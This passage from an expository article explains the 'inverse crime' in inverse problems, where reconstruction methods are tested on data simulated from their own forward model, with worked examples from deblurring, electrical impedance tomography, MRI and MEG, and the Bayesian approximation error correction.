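# The inverse crime: testing reconstruction methods on data simulated from their own model

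## Inverse problems, simulated data and the origin of the term

An *inverse crime* is testing a method on simulated data from the same model the method assumes, or nearly the same one. The term comes from the mathematics of inverse problems, in which researchers work out hidden causes from indirect measurements, such as the inside of a body from X-ray images or the shape of an object from the waves that bounce off it. The mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress put the term into print in the early 1990s as a warning against the practice. Real measurements never follow a model exactly, and this kind of test leaves out the mismatch, so a method can do far better in the test than in use. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have argued about the same practice, and it also occurs in tests of tools for finding concepts inside neural networks.

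### Forward models and inverse problems

Take a blurred photograph. Anyone who has the sharp picture, and knows how badly the camera was out of focus, can compute the blurred one, because each blurred pixel is a weighted average of the sharp pixels around it. A rule like this, which predicts the measurements from the hidden quantity, is a *forward model*. Sharpening the photograph means recovering the hidden quantity from the measurements, and that task is an *inverse problem*. Siltanen (2010), in *Computational Inverse Problems*, a set of lecture notes, puts both into one line:

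$$m = Ax + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ lists the pixel values of the sharp picture, the matrix $A$ blurs it, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $m$ is the photograph the camera produces. Going from $x$ to $m$ is easy. The inverse problem is to find something close to $x$ given only $m$.

Some inverse problems are easy. Siltanen points out that turning a photographic negative into a positive is no harder than the opposite. Research concentrates on *ill-posed* problems, which break at least one of three conditions that go back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard: a solution must exist, there must be at most one, and it must be stable, meaning that a small change in the data changes the answer only a little.

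Deblurring can break all three. Suppose a blur gives each pixel in a single row half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. If the sharp row gains a fine stripe, one grey level lighter on the even pixels and one darker on the odd ones, the blur turns the stripe into 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Leaving aside the ends of the row, adding the stripe does not change the blurred photograph, so the solution is not unique. A solution may also not exist, because camera noise can easily add such a stripe to the photograph, and no sharp picture can produce a blurred one that contains it.

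If the weights change slightly, to 0.52 for the pixel itself and 0.24 for each neighbour, the stripe survives at 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 of its strength, and every photograph has exactly one sharp original. But to restore the stripe, the computer has to multiply it by 25, and it multiplies any noise with the same pattern by 25 as well. Other blurs are much worse. Kaipio and Somersalo (2005), in *Statistical and Computational Inverse Problems*, work through a smooth, bell-shaped blur for which the factor grows exponentially as the detail gets finer. Practical methods therefore look for a nearby answer that small errors cannot change much, instead of simply undoing $A$. Mathematicians call this regularisation.

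### Why researchers make their own data

A real blurred photograph is a poor test of a sharpening program because there is usually no sharp original to compare the output with. So researchers take a sharp picture, blur it by computer, add some noise, run the program on the result and compare the output with the original. The *simulator* is the model and code that produce the test data. The *solver* is the method being tested, together with the forward model it assumes.

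Simulation also makes mistakes easier to find. *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, a textbook chapter on a University of Helsinki course page, recommends extensive tests on simulated data first, because a programmer can check each new part of the code in turn. With measured data, the source of a difficulty may be very hard to trace.

In Colton and Kress's own field, inverse scattering, researchers have less choice about using simulated data. In *Elektromagnetische Wellen*, a farewell lecture at Göttingen, Kress (2010) compared the task to standing on the shore of a lake and working out a boat's position and shape from the waves that arrive. Practical applications include finding abnormal tissue by ultrasound and defects in train axles. As Colton and Kress (2017) explain in *Looking Back on Inverse Scattering Theory*, no explicit formula gives the scattered wave when a flat wave front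 strikes an obstacle, so tests of inverse methods usually rely on waves computed by a forward program. Real measurements of known objects do exist, and Kress showed one recognisable reconstruction from them, of an aluminium triangle.

Many solvers already contain a forward program, because they work by guessing a shape, computing the waves it would scatter, comparing these with the data and correcting the guess. Since this code is already written and debugged, it is tempting to use it to make the test data too. According to *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on a technique that maps electrical conductivity inside a body, doing so is even a natural first check of the program. It becomes cheating when the tester goes on using the same code to find out how good the method is.

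### "No connection"

The warning appears in Colton and Kress's *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory*, now in its fourth edition, and Wirgin (2004) quotes it in *The inverse crime*. "In order to avoid trivial inversion", Colton and Kress write, it is crucial that the synthetic data come from "a forward solver which has no connection to the inverse solver".

The exact date is a little uncertain. Wirgin lists the first edition as 1992, while Colton and Kress later gave 1993 as the year the term first appeared in print. They trace the idea to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the development of inverse algorithms was accelerating. The phrase may have spread by word of mouth before it was printed, since Kaipio and Somersalo credit it to a survey talk by Kress.

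The 2017 essay is slightly more explicit than the book about why the inversion is trivial, because it refers to trivial inversions of *finite-dimensional* problems. The outline of a boat is a continuous curve, and so is the record of the waves around it. A computer replaces both with finitely many numbers on a grid or mesh, which is called *discretisation*. If one program both makes the data and inverts them, the whole test uses only those numbers. An exact answer is then sure to exist, because the program has just used it to produce the data. With measured waves, Colton and Kress note, errors in the data mean that in general there is no exact solution. Adding artificial noise to simulated data also removes the exact answer, but the noise is then the only error in the data.

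In another passage that Wirgin quotes, Colton and Kress wrote that it was "no surprise" to see a boundary "recovered pretty well" when the solver had generated the data itself. Wirgin objects to the word "trivial" and thinks the inverse crime is sometimes worth committing.

### Into statistics and the classroom

Kaipio and Somersalo, who treat inverse problems as problems of statistical inference, recast Colton and Kress's rule about programs in terms of the researcher's belief that the computational model is exact. They define inverse crimes as any features of the numerical methods that make a problem less ill-posed than it really is and so give unrealistically good results. In practice, they add, this happens when the simulated data come from the same model and discretisation that the solver uses.

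The wider version suits Kaipio and Somersalo's book, much of which deals with *model error*, the difference between what the real system produces and what the assumed forward model predicts. They complain that the classical literature usually takes the equations behind the observations as exactly known. They returned to the subject in a journal article, *Statistical inverse problems* (Kaipio and Somersalo, 2007), which has "inverse crimes" in its subtitle. The article starts from the premise that discretisation itself introduces an error, which is unwise to neglect when the problem is ill-posed. It has more than 400 citations in Scopus, a database of scholarly literature.

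By then the inverse crime was becoming standard teaching material. Siltanen's notes contain perhaps the clearest demonstration. The hidden signal is a line with two raised plateaus, the blur is a short moving average, and the crude solver just multiplies the data by the inverse of the blur matrix. Siltanen first simulated the data with the solver's own matrix on a 64-point grid, then simulated them again on a 487-point grid and interpolated the result down to 64 points. The error is the size of the difference between the true signal and the reconstruction, as a percentage of the size of the true signal.

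| Where the data came from | Error without noise | Error with a little noise |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's own 64-point grid | 0% | 40% |
| A 487-point grid, interpolated to 64 | 40% | 100% |

A reconstruction that was zero everywhere would also have an error of 100%. The 40% error without noise is striking because the data had no added error and the blur was the same continuous blur as before. The change of grid, with the interpolation it required, caused as much error as the noise had on the solver's own grid. The sizes of these errors are not typical, because plain inversion is about as fragile as a solver can be, and Siltanen chose it to show the instability before moving on to regularisation. Committing the inverse crime does not guarantee a good result either, since plain inversion on the solver's own data returned no numbers with 128 points instead of 64.

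A demonstration in *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a chapter from a current course on computational imaging, reconstructs a smooth signal twice, once from data that fit the solver's model and once from data with a slight blur that the solver ignores. The chapter describes the mismatched case as less favourable, but the printed errors are 0.0191 for the matching data and 0.0189 for the mismatched data. The errors are so close because the solver's matrix is the identity, which leaves a signal unchanged, so inverting it amplifies nothing, and because a slight blur hardly changes a smooth signal. Siltanen's mismatch was also small, but the inversion amplified it greatly.

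### Where authors draw the line

Everyone who uses the term agrees that the simulator and solver can be too similar, but it is less clear how much similarity is too much, and Wirgin was right to ask what "no connection" means. Taken literally, the demand is impossible to meet, because two programs that compute how sound scatters off an obstacle will normally share at least the equation for sound. Colton and Kress, in their later account, refer to a forward *algorithm* with no connection to the inverse *algorithm*, which suggests that they wanted the numerical methods to differ but accepted the same physics in both.

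Many authors define the inverse crime in terms of the grid. For Siltanen, the crime is to simulate and reconstruct on the same grid, and the odd number 487 ensures that the fine grid is not a multiple of the coarse one. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* prefers an independent forward model but accepts, as the bare minimum, a mesh that is much finer than the solver's and does not simply subdivide it. *Generalized sampling* (2013) considers measurements of a signal's frequencies and criticises two discretisations. The first assumes that the unknown signal consists of pixels. The second, which the paper considers more serious, replaces the integral that defines the frequencies with a finite sum, so the simulated data are a rather poor approximation to what an instrument would record.

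Others want the simulation to use different physics from the reconstruction, as well as a different grid. Wirgin's definition of the inverse crime covers using the same, or very nearly the same, "theoretical ingredients" in both, whatever the grid. *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* calls using the same blur in both a serious crime, because nobody knows the exact blur of a real photograph, and calls using the same blur on the same mesh an "inverse felony". To avoid the crime, the chapter computes the data on a finer grid and widens the simulated blur only slightly, from 0.04 to 0.041.

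The choice determines what counts as a remedy. A finer grid is enough if the crime is reusing the grid, but not if it is reusing the physics, because the simulation and the inversion would still share the same equations and the same model of the instrument. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which presents a learned method for scientific inverse problems, defines the crime as using the same *mathematical model* to generate training data and to test the inversion, but its check changes only the numerical scheme. For scattering, the training data came from an eighth-order scheme and the test data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes, where a higher order means a more accurate approximation of the equations. This is a fair test of sensitivity to numerical error, but it cannot show what happens when the equations themselves are wrong.

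Machine learning has made it even harder to say what counts as an inverse crime, because a neural network may contain no forward program at all. Two papers that each used one process to make both their training data and their test data disagree on whether this is an inverse crime. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that it could be called one, on a reading of Colton and Kress that forbids any forward model "related to" the solver, but defends the choice. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) denies committing one, because its solver never used the software that computed X-ray measurements from images and learned only from pairs of images and measurements. The paper adds that in a real application, training data and new measurements might well come from the same device.

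That argument works for a solver that learns from the device's own measurements. It is much weaker for one that learns from simulations and is then used on a real scanner, because the simulator's errors reach the solver through the training pairs just as they would through shared code. *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* would count this case as an inverse crime. Its examples include training and testing on samples from the same simplistic random process, and even testing only on images from the same narrow range as the training images. The course describes the crime as a "general attitude", the habit of evaluating a method in unrealistically favourable conditions.

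This definition is broad enough to cover much ordinary research, including work by people who have never heard of the term. It also shifts attention from the rule against the practice to the evidence such tests provide. Any field that tests its methods on simulated data has to decide how much a method's success on data from its own model shows.

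## How a shared model hides error, and how the error can be estimated

An inverse crime leaves model error out of the test, and in an ill-posed problem that error is often the most damaging. Simple algebra shows how the error drops out, and a method from Kaipio and Somersalo can estimate it and add it back if a better model exists.

### The term that drops out

Suppose that a real system turns a hidden quantity $x$ into measurements $y$ according to

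$$y = Tx + e$$

where the matrix $T$ describes what the system really does and $e$ is random noise. The solver contains only an approximation to $T$, the matrix $A$, and the crudest solver multiplies the data by the inverse of $A$. Since $T$ equals $A + (T - A)$, the result is

$$A^{-1}y = x + A^{-1}(T-A)x + A^{-1}e$$

The answer is the true $x$ plus two errors, one from the noise and one from the model error, $(T-A)x$. Inverting $A$ can amplify both. In a *matched test*, the simulator and the solver share a model, so $T = A$ and the model error is zero for every $x$.

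An example with two unknown numbers shows how much this can hide. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first measurement is the sum of the two numbers. The second is the same sum with 1% more weight on the second number, so the numbers can be told apart only by the small difference between the measurements. Matched data are (2, 2.01). The solver divides the difference, 0.01, by the extra weight, 0.01, and gets the true value of the second number, 1. It then subtracts 1 from 2 and gets the true value of the first, also 1.

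If the last entry of the true matrix is instead 1.02, the data become (2, 2.02), their difference is 0.02, and the same solver returns (0, 2). The data have changed by about a third of one percent, but the error is as large as the true solution. For a general $x = (x_1, x_2)$, this solver returns $(x_1 - x_2,\ 2x_2)$. A tester who simulates data with $A$ will never detect this error, however many examples the test includes.

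### A blur 2.5% too wide

*Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* demonstrates the same effect with 64 unknowns, the values of a signal at 64 grid points on an interval of length 1. The blur is a smooth bump that reaches 0.04 to either side of each point. It covers five grid points, so each data value is a weighted average of five neighbouring signal values. Applying the inverse of the matrix of these weights to noise-free data made with the same matrix appears to recover the signal perfectly, but the reconstruction is useless once the data include random noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the signal's peak.

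The chapter generates its data with the wider blur of 0.041. It computes the blurred signal at 1,000 points, using 400 quadrature points to approximate the blur integral, then interpolates to the solver's 64 points. The plain inversion now fails even without added noise.

The inverse matrix acts on each wave in the signal separately. It hardly changes slow waves, but it multiplies a wave with 24 cycles across the interval by about 176, because the 64-point version of the blur reduces that wave to 0.57% of its amplitude. Amplifying waves like this one turns 1% noise into a typical error of nearly 40% of the signal's peak at each point.

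The chapter changes the grid and the width of the blur together, but their effects on this same wave can be separated. The continuous blur with the original half-width of 0.04 leaves 1.7% of the wave, three times as much as the solver's matrix allows for, so the wave comes back at three times its true strength. Widening the blur to a half-width of 0.041 raises this to 4.4 times. The grid therefore causes more of the error in this wave than the wider blur does.

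### Why extra noise does not make up for it

Noise and model error behave differently, so adding noise to matched data, even more than the instrument produces, does not make up for the missing model error. It is still better than testing without noise, and it would have exposed the plain inversion above.

In the two-number example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the second measurement harms a single estimate about as much as the model error of 0.01 did. Averaging 100 repeated measurements cuts the typical error from noise in each number from 1 to 0.1, because the noise varies between measurements. The model error stays the same, so the solver still returns (0, 2) after 100 repeats. A tester who used matched data with noise would recommend taking more measurements, which would not reduce the error caused by the model.

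Model error also depends on $x$, whereas instrument noise often does not. In the example, the error is 0.01 times the second number in $x$, so it is zero for $x$ = (1, 0). For $x$ = (1, 3) it is three times as large as before, and the solver returns (−2, 6).

With many measurements, the errors also form a pattern. In the lecture *Inverse Crimes, Model Discrepacy and Statistical Error Modeling*, Somersalo compares voltages computed on a fine and a coarse mesh for electrical impedance tomography, which maps the conductivity inside a body from currents and voltages at electrodes on its surface. The differences between the two sets of voltages do not average to zero, and they are strongly correlated across measurements. For this reason, Somersalo does not simply assume a larger noise variance. Somersalo also says that the model error is larger than the noise when the data are of high quality.

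A solver can turn such a pattern into objects that do not exist. Calvetti, Dunlop and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative updating of model error for Bayesian inversion*, simulated a disc with 16 electrodes on a mesh of 2,418 nodes and reconstructed its conductivity on a mesh of 877. The noise was only 0.1% of the largest voltage, but artefacts around the edges of the electrodes completely overshadowed the real inclusions. The coarse mesh could not represent the sharp changes in voltage there, and the solver compensated with false conductivity. Adding random noise to data simulated on the coarse mesh would not have produced these artefacts.

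Anyone who runs a simulation knows the true $x$, so they can measure the model error by running both models on it without noise and subtracting the results. *VASTO* (2026), a method for reconstructing blood vessels and the flow inside them from X-ray projections, simulates its data on a 160 × 160 mesh and reconstructs on an 80 × 80 mesh with longer time steps. At the true geometry, the two models' predictions differ by 1.2%. This number is useful to report, but it does not show how large the error will be after inversion. In the two-number example, a much smaller difference in the data ruined the answer.

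An estimate of the model error is more useful when compared with the noise. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) tests a learned method for reconstructing X-ray images against a classical one, first on matched data and then on data from a finer grid. With 20 viewing angles, the average size of the model error was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the interpolation, while the noise ranged from 0.28 to 5.66. On matched data, the learned method led by 2.1 to 3.9 decibels of image quality, depending on the number of angles. Using finer-grid data instead changed that lead by at most 0.26 decibels. The inverse crime was nearly harmless in this comparison because the noise was so much larger than the error from the grid. The paper also notes that its finer-grid data still contain model error when no noise is added.

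### Estimating the missing error

The method that Kaipio and Somersalo proposed, the *Bayesian approximation error* approach, treats the model error as an extra kind of noise and estimates its statistics in advance. It needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the solver assumes about $x$ before seeing any data. It also needs two forward models, an accurate one and the cheaper one that the solver will use. The procedure is as follows:

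1. Draw a possible $x$ from the prior.
2. Run the accurate model and the cheap model on it, without noise.
3. Subtract the cheap model's prediction from the accurate one's and keep the difference.
4. Repeat this for many draws, and compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the differences. The covariance records how much the error in each measurement varies and how errors in different measurements vary together.
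5. Run the solver on the real data with the cheap model, but subtract $\mu$ from the data and add $\Sigma$ to the covariance of the noise, $\Gamma$.

If the prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$, the estimate is the $x$ that minimises

$$(y-\mu-Ax)^{T}(\Gamma+\Sigma)^{-1}(y-\mu-Ax) + x^{T}C^{-1}x$$

The expression adds a penalty for misfit to the data to a penalty for being improbable under the prior. (The raised $T$ means "transpose" and is unrelated to the matrix $T$.) Including $\Sigma$ makes the solver give less weight to combinations of measurements in which the approximate model tends to be wrong, whereas only increasing the noise variance would make it give less weight to all of them.

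We can work out the two-number example by hand. Suppose that the prior is N(0, $I$), so that each number independently has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the measurement noise is negligible. The last entry is 1.02 in the accurate model and 1.01 in the approximate one, so the models differ only in the second measurement, by $0.01x_2$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01.

With the data (2, 2.02), the first measurement still fixes the sum of the two numbers at 2. The difference between the measurements still gives 2 for the second number, but now with a standard deviation of 1. Given that sum, the prior for the second number has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/3, or about 1.33. The estimate is therefore about (0.67, 1.33), with a standard deviation of 0.58 for each number, where the solver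 previously gave (0, 2) with almost no uncertainty. Both numbers in the true answer, (1, 1), are now within one standard deviation of the estimate.

There are two reasons not to solve with the accurate model even when it is available. The first is computing time. A solver may have to run its forward model many times for each new set of data, whereas the runs of the accurate model in step 2 are done once, before any measurements arrive. The second is that the accurate model may contain something unknown. Suppose the last entry is known only to be 1.01 give or take 0.01, rather than exactly 1.02. Drawing a random entry along with each $x$ in step 1 gives model errors with the same mean and standard deviation as before, and therefore the same estimate. The stated uncertainty is then also right on average, with a typical error of 0.58 in each number over many draws of the entry and of $x$. If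 the entry is always 1.02, the typical error is only 0.33, so the stated uncertainty is too cautious.

The example also shows when the inverse crime matters. The table below gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in each number for a solver that uses the prior, averaged over the noise and draws of $x$. The first measurement is exact, and the second has noise. The true last entry is 1.01 in the matched test and 1.02 in the other two columns.

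| Standard deviation of the noise | Matched test | Real system, model error ignored | Real system, model error estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

When the noise is ten times the model error, the matched test predicts the real performance very well. When the noise is a tenth of the model error, the matched test makes the solver look about ten times better than it is. More surprisingly, a better instrument makes the results worse if the solver ignores the model error, because the solver then trusts the misleading measurement more. (In the middle row, ignoring the error does no harm, because the larger true entry happens to offset the pull of the prior.)

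Nissinen's doctoral thesis, *Modelling errors in electrical impedance tomography* (2011), describes the same behaviour in earlier simulations of optical tomography, which images tissue with light. When the solver ignored the model error, the estimates got worse as the noise fell below the level of that error. With the Bayesian approximation error approach, the estimates kept improving.

### Chests and water tanks

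The calculation above treats the model error as independent of $x$, although the error is exactly 0.01 times $x_2$. The method with this simplification is called the *enhanced error model*. The *complete error model* also estimates how the model error and $x$ vary together. In the two-number example, with 1.02 known to be the true entry, the complete version would find the exact relation between them, which amounts to replacing $A$ with $T$, and would return (1, 1).

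Nissinen compared the two on a realistic problem, electrical impedance tomography of the chest. The shape of the patient's chest is usually unknown, so the solver uses a standard shape, in this case a circle. Nissinen built a prior for chest shapes from the outlines in 150 CT scans, drew 1,000 shapes and conductivity patterns, and computed the voltages for each draw twice, once with the drawn shape and once with the circle. In a simulated measurement of a chest with lungs and a heart, the relative error of the reconstruction was 35.5% without correction for the model error, 21.9% with the enhanced model and 15.4% with the complete one. The two corrected solvers took slightly less time than the uncorrected one.

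The improvement from 21.9% to 15.4% shows that the dependence on $x$ can matter a good deal in practice. It came mainly from more accurate conductivity values, since the organs had similar shapes in both images. Achieving it also took more samples, because the 150 outlines alone were too few to estimate how the error and the conductivity vary together.

These percentages come from a single simulated chest, but the approach has also been tested in the laboratory. *Approximation Errors in Electrical Impedance Tomography* (Nissinen, Heikkinen and Kaipio, 2007) reported its first use on real data. One experiment in Nissinen's thesis used a tank with water 42 cm deep, while the solver used a depth of 46 cm. Correcting only for the coarse mesh left errors near the water's surface. Correcting for both the mesh and the unknown depth reduced them, although the error statistics came from just twelve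 possible depths and a uniform conductivity.

In another tank, Nissinen smeared Vaseline on two electrodes to change their electrical contact with the water. The usual remedy is to estimate every electrode's contact along with the conductivity, on a fine mesh. The approximation error approach instead corrected a coarse-mesh model, and it produced a similar image in 0.78% of the time. This is probably the best practical argument for the method, since the two images were about equally good and the measurements were real.

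### Later versions

The prior covers everything $x$ might have been, but the data usually rule out much of it. Calvetti and colleagues therefore repeat the estimation of the model error. After correcting for the error as above, they draw new values of $x$ from the resulting distribution, compute the differences between the two models for those values, and solve again with the original data.

In the two-number example, the first round leaves the second number at about 1.33, so the second round uses a model error of about 0.013 instead of zero. The second round gives an estimate of (1.2, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the third gives about (0.86, 1.14) with a standard deviation of 0.38. The estimates fall on alternate sides of the truth but get closer each time.

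In general, the repeated correction does not reach the estimate that the accurate model would give. Calvetti and colleagues tested it on a one-dimensional problem with 1,023 grid points in the accurate model and as few as 15 in the coarse one. With 15 points, the estimate was 0.30 away from the accurate model's estimate when the model error was ignored, and 0.19 away after the repeated correction. But the correction also made the stated uncertainty less accurate, raising the error in the covariance from 0.038 to 0.068.

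Schneider and Helin (2026), in *Optimal approximation error approach in Bayesian inverse problems*, address the uncertainty more directly. They choose the mean and covariance of the extra noise so that the solver's final probability distribution for $x$ loses as little information as possible, on average, compared with the accurate model's. They prove that the enhanced error model instead solves the problem of matching the probability of the data given $x$, which helps to explain why it can give good estimates without the right uncertainty.

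*Taylor Approximation Variance Reduction for Approximation Errors in PDE-constrained Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025) proposes reducing the computation with control variates, a standard statistical technique for getting accurate averages from fewer samples, so that the computationally intensive model has to run less often. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), a review of the field, points out two weaknesses. The computation is heavy, and a normal distribution may describe the model error poorly, especially when the error depends strongly on the input.

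### The need for a better model

All these versions depend on the accurate model being closer to reality than the solver's model. Somersalo acknowledges in a lecture that measuring the gap between a model and reality this way means replacing reality with a "pretty good" model. Any error that the two models share cancels when the method subtracts one from the other.

Suppose that in the two-number example the true last entry is 1.03, while the supposedly accurate model still has 1.02. The data are now (2, 2.03). The enhanced error model gives (0.33, 1.67) with a standard deviation of 0.58, so the truth is a little over one standard deviation away. The complete error model, which treats 1.02 as exact, gives (0.5, 1.5) with almost no uncertainty. This estimate is closer to the truth, but its reported uncertainty is much too small, as the original solver's was. The enhanced error model is cruder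 but safer here because it overestimates the uncertainty.

The prior also has to cover the truth. Nissinen also imaged a chest-shaped tank containing saline and organs made of agar, and estimated the tank's shape along with the conductivity. This worked when the true shape was reasonably probable under the prior, and failed when it was not. Calvetti and Somersalo (2026), in *Spotlight, priorsketching and Bayesian approximation error paradigms*, state the same requirement for a simulated body of unknown shape. Their solver leaves out the combinations of measurements that the model error affects most, and it removed the visible artefacts after five random draws of the shape. But the true shape came from the same random family as the draws, so this was a matched test of the correction, as in an inverse crime, and could not show what happens with a shape outside that family.

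Real measurements avoid this problem, but then the truth may be unknown. Calvetti and Somersalo also used X-ray data from a real lotus root. Their accurate model divided the image into 128 × 128 pixels. The coarser one kept the small pixels in the central quarter of the image and merged the rest into 12 large blocks. Ignoring the model error blurred the centre and put a halo around it, and in places the image was off by about a third of its full range of values. Correcting for this error with 250 draws from the prior reduced the discrepancy about tenfold. Nobody had a true image of the root, so they measured the discrepancy from the accurate model's reconstruction. An error in the X-ray physics shared by both models would therefore have appeared in both images and gone unnoticed.

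## What the simulator and the solver can share

The value of a simulated test depends on what the simulator and the solver share. They can share the grid, the physics and geometry of the measurement, the noise and the prior. If the solver learns from examples, the same program may generate its training data and the test data. Earlier processing may also have made test data from a public archive easier to reconstruct. Changing one of these parts does not reveal the errors that the others hide.

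### The grid

*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends simulating on a mesh that is much finer than the solver's and does not simply subdivide it. The finer mesh makes the simulated voltages more accurate. A simple subdivision is a problem because it cuts each of the solver's cells into smaller ones and so keeps all the old cell boundaries. If the tester draws an object along those boundaries, the solver can represent it exactly, which would be very unlikely with a real object.

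Suppose a solver divides an interval of length 1 into four equal cells and gives each cell one value. It can represent a bar from 0 to 0.5 exactly. If the bar ends at 0.6, the solver's best fit gives the third cell a value of 0.4, with a relative error of 32%. With 64 cells, the error for a bar of about this length can still reach 8%. For the same reason, the paper warns against reconstructing on a mesh that follows the object's outline, unless the method openly uses the outline as prior information.

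### Fourier data from pixel images

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a shared grid affects the measurements as well as the object. An MRI scanner does not record pixels. It measures how strongly the signal from the body varies as a wave with one cycle across the field of view, with two cycles, and so on. For a one-dimensional object $f(x)$ in a field of view of length 1, the measurement for $k$ cycles is the continuous Fourier transform:

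$$\hat f(k) = \int_0^1 f(x)\, e^{-2\pi i k x}\, dx$$

A tester who starts from an image with $N$ pixels often computes a sum instead, the discrete Fourier transform:

$$\hat f_N(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j)\, e^{-2\pi i k x_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the centre of pixel $j$. The sum treats all the signal in a pixel as if it came from the centre. This approximation is good for slow waves, which hardly change across one pixel, and poor for fast waves.

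For a bright bar that fills half of the field of view, on a grid of eight pixels, the wave with one cycle has a true amplitude of 0.318, and the sum gives 0.327. For three cycles, the true amplitude is 0.106 and the sum gives 0.135, which is 28% too high. More pixels would improve both values, but a finer grid also includes faster waves, and for this bar the sum is up to 57% too high for the fastest ones.

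None of this shows up if the solver uses the same sum as the simulator, because inverting the discrete transform turns the simulated data back into a perfect bar. Given the true amplitudes at the same frequencies, this solver returns 0.94 instead of 1 in the pixels just inside the bar's edges, and 0.06 instead of 0 just outside them. Using more pixels makes the ripple narrower but doesn't reduce its height.

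The problem is common in compressed sensing, which reconstructs images from unusually few measurements by assuming that the images have a simple description. *Generalized sampling* points out that the discrete transform is the field's standard model. A solver built on that transform can do poorly on real data and artificially well on simulated data.

One remedy is to use a test object, or phantom, whose continuous Fourier transform has an exact formula. Guerquin-Kern, Lejeune and colleagues constructed such phantoms from ellipses and smooth outlines in *Realistic Analytical Phantoms for Parallel Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2012). In a typical reconstruction experiment, they found that data simulated from pixel images gave overly optimistic results compared with data from the exact formula. A cruder remedy is to compute the sum on a much finer pixel image and keep only the slow waves. For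 the bar above, going from eight pixels to 64 reduces the error at three cycles from 28% to 0.4%.

### Physics and geometry

Magnetoencephalography measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Helbling (2025), in *Inferring laminar origins of MEG signals with optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs)*, asked whether scalp sensors could show if a signal came from the deep or the superficial layers of the cortex. The cortex is only 2 to 5 mm thick, so small errors in the forward model could matter a great deal. Helbling simulated small patches of activity at 60 places on the cortex's outer surface and 60 on its inner surface, and recorded how often the solver identified the correct surface, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

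Most of these simulations use one forward model for both simulation and reconstruction. Helbling acknowledges this, and notes that the practice is common in the field and that critics call it an inverse crime. As a check, Helbling then shifted each sensor in the simulator by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 mm in each direction. Helbling also increased the number of possible source positions on each surface from 32,212 to 35,433, so the simulated sources no longer lay exactly on the solver's points.

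The change had a large effect on one combination of methods. The reconstruction method, multiple sparse priors, explains the data with a few active patches from a fixed set. Helbling applied it to the whole brain, once for each surface, and chose the surface that explained the data better. With the shared model, the choice was almost always right, even when the noise in a single trial was about 30 times as strong as the signal (the solver had 200 trials). With the altered simulator, accuracy was better than chance only at the lowest noise level, where the noise was less than twice as strong as the signal.

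Another analysis with the same reconstruction method was unaffected. It reconstructs activity on both surfaces at once and compares them only in the region where activity changed most. A different reconstruction method, a beamformer, lost some accuracy when the noise was low but performed about as well overall. A tester who used only the shared model would have had no reason to prefer either of these to the combination that failed.

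Helbling suspects that the failure occurred because the solver's fixed patches no longer lined up with the true sources. In another experiment that supports this, Helbling left the sources on the solver's points but introduced errors of 1 to 4 mm in the markers that align the sensors with the brain scan, and the same combination of methods stayed above 90% accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because those errors moved all the sensors together and the sensor array was denser, but it suggests that the shared grid mattered more than the exact sensor positions. The simulator's grid had only 10% more points than the solver's, so the misalignment alone was probably enough to cause the failure.

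The altered simulator still shared much with the solver, including cortical surfaces from the same brain scan and a simplified model of how the head affects the magnetic field. The test therefore showed that the analysis that passed can tolerate small errors of position, but errors in the head model or the shape of the cortex might affect it differently. Simulating the data with a more detailed head model and reconstructing with the simple one would test the effect of head-model errors.

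### Noise

Testers usually add independent Gaussian noise with the same variance to every measurement, and many solvers assume exactly such noise. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* accepts the assumption for some tightly controlled laboratory experiments, but not for patients. In patients, the contact between electrodes and skin varies, and the body moves and changes shape, which causes errors that are correlated between measurements.

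The paper also criticizes vague descriptions such as "5% random noise was added". If this means 5% of the largest voltage, the noise may obscure the smallest voltages, whereas 5% of each voltage would leave them usable. A single set of random numbers can also make a method look unusually good or bad, so the paper recommends repeating the reconstruction with many sets. It adds that Matlab, a popular program for numerical work, began every session with the same sequence of random numbers unless the user changed the setting. Many researchers may therefore have tested their methods on the same noise.

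Averaging 200 trials improves the ratio of signal to independent sensor noise about 14-fold. When Helbling added five other active brain sources to the simulation, averaging improved the ratio only about 1.3-fold, because the interference was similar in every trial. With this interference, the whole-brain analysis with multiple sparse priors chose the correct surface 61% of the time, and the analysis restricted to the active region did so 93% of the time. The pattern of the interference was not the only reason for the drop to 61%, because the interference left after averaging was also much stronger than the sensor noise in the main simulations. Still, a test with independent noise alone would again not have revealed the difference between the two analyses.

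### The prior

Using a finer mesh does not necessarily avoid the inverse crime entirely, even if it appears to. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (Causon, Iglesias and Tretyakov, 2026) studies a manufacturing process in which resin flows into a mat of fibres inside a mould. The unknown is the mat's permeability at each point, or how easily resin passes through it, and the data are pressure readings from sensors in the mould.

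One paper generated its data on a finer mesh than the solver used, "to avoid inverse crimes". In one dimension, the simulator had 1,000 cells and the solver had 250. In two dimensions, the simulator had 5,458 elements and the solver had 3,386, so the simulator's mesh was only about 27% finer in each direction.

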